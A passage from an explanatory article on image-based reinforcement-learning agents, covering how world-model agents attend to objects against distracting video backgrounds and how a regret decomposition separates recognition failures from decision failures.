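R2-Dreamer does best when the video plays in order and worst when it is shuffled, although the frames come from the same clips. An agent that copes with one kind of moving background may therefore not cope with another. These agents saw the video backgrounds throughout training, so the scores don't show how they would react to a sudden change of background.

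Another series of tests made the object look more and more like the background. The agent's actions changed the texture, size and shape of a figure that appeared at a random place in front of a video frame. The figure's textures came from an unrelated source at the first level and were pieces of the background videos at the second. At the third, the figure was also half transparent and had soft edges. There was no reward, so the researchers trained probes to read the figure's properties from the network's activity.

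The table shows how much of StarWM's attention fell on the figure, which covered about 12% of the image, and how accurate the probes were (guessing would score 0.25). The first number in each pair is for the current frame, and the second is for the network's prediction 15 steps ahead.

| Level | Attention on the figure | StarWM, texture | StarWM, shape | DreamerV3, texture | DreamerV3, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
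| Unrelated texture | 82% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.26 |
| Background texture | 57% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.60 / 0.26 |
| Blended into background | 37% | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.25 |

StarWM's attention to the figure weakens as the figure becomes harder to see, but even at the last level the figure gets about three times its share. Probes can still identify its texture at that level but can hardly identify its shape, so the network attends to the right place but fails to extract the shape. Blending the edges removes much of the outline from the picture itself, which may explain this failure.

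Low contrast didn't hurt StarWM on a walking task either. When the researchers faded the walker's colours to match the video, StarWM scored 893 with the video in order and 890 with it shuffled, compared with 905 and 851 with the usual colours.

StarWM has more trouble with objects that the agent doesn't control. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target that never moves, so inverse dynamics can't learn anything from the target. StarWM scored 690 with shuffled video but only 391 with the video in order, where DreamerV3 scored 881. The contrastive loss can explain the drop, because it favours whatever stays similar from one frame to the next and differs between episodes. This is true of both the target and a continuous video, so StarWM can encode the video instead of the target. Adding the reward loss raised the score from 391 to 789.

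Recordings of a realistic robot-arm task showed the same preference for things that move. The tip of the gripper covered 1.9% of the image and received 16.6% of the attention, and moving blocks also received far more than their share. Motionless blocks received no more attention than their usual position in the image would predict, which would be a problem if the robot had to pick one up next.

### Did the agent look elsewhere, or fail to recognise the object?

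An agent that fails after a texture change may have been relying on something other than the task-relevant object, such as the wallpaper, or it may have relied on the right object but not recognised its new appearance. In the first case, the agent needs training that breaks the link between the wallpaper and the goal. In the second, it needs training with more varied versions of the object.

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that begins to separate the two. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decision part, which turns the features into actions. They then compare three scores in the changed game:

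- V₁, the score of the agent trained in the original game
- V₂, the score after they keep that encoder fixed and retrain only the decision part in the changed game
- V₃, the score of an agent trained entirely in the changed game

The total loss, V₃ − V₁, is the sum of a decision loss, V₂ − V₁, and a recognition loss, V₃ − V₂. If retraining the decision part restores the score, the features still contained the information the agent needed. If it doesn't, the encoder had failed to extract that information.

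The experiments used small mazes where the agent fetches a key and unlocks a door in one of three places. In training, the colour of the key and door revealed the door's location, but in the changed mazes both were grey. The experiments also used a version of Pong that always ran the same way, with a frame counter on the screen and extra pictures beside the game. The table shows the average losses, scaled so that 1 is about the largest possible.

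| Agent | Change | Total loss | Decision loss | Recognition loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, sees everything | Grey key and door | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Maze, false doors hide the real one | Grey key and door | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Pong, sees only the counter | New starting states | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Pong, counter hidden | New extra pictures | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The second and third agents could rely only on a shortcut, and most of their loss is recognition loss, as expected. The first agent could see the door, and it regained most of its score after its decision part was retrained, although results varied widely between runs.

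The agent in the last row has a recognition loss of zero, but it may have been ignoring the playing field and using the extra pictures, which contained the same information about the game. An encoder can preserve information that the agent never used, as the probes of untrained Atari networks showed, and retraining lets the decision part start using it. A low recognition loss therefore shows that the features still contained information about the object, but not that the agent relied on it before retraining.

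Moving the object would fill this gap. In the house with the fridge, a tester could move the fridge, first with its familiar look and then with the new one. The table shows what three invented agents would do.

| Agent | Familiar fridge, moved | New fridge, moved |
|---|---|---|
| Navigates by the walls | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place |
| Knows only the familiar fridge | Goes to the fridge | Fails to go to it |
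| Recognises both fridges | Goes to the fridge | Goes to the fridge |

Moving the familiar fridge shows whether the agent relied on it. If it did, moving the new one shows whether it still does after the change of appearance. For an agent like the second, the tester can also check whether the new fridge affects its path. If the agent steers around it like an ordinary obstacle, it has detected the fridge without recognising it as the goal. If its action probabilities stay the same wherever the new fridge stands, the fridge's position no longer affects its decisions. Retraining only the layers after the encoder would then show whether the encoder no longer represents the fridge or the later layers no longer use that information.
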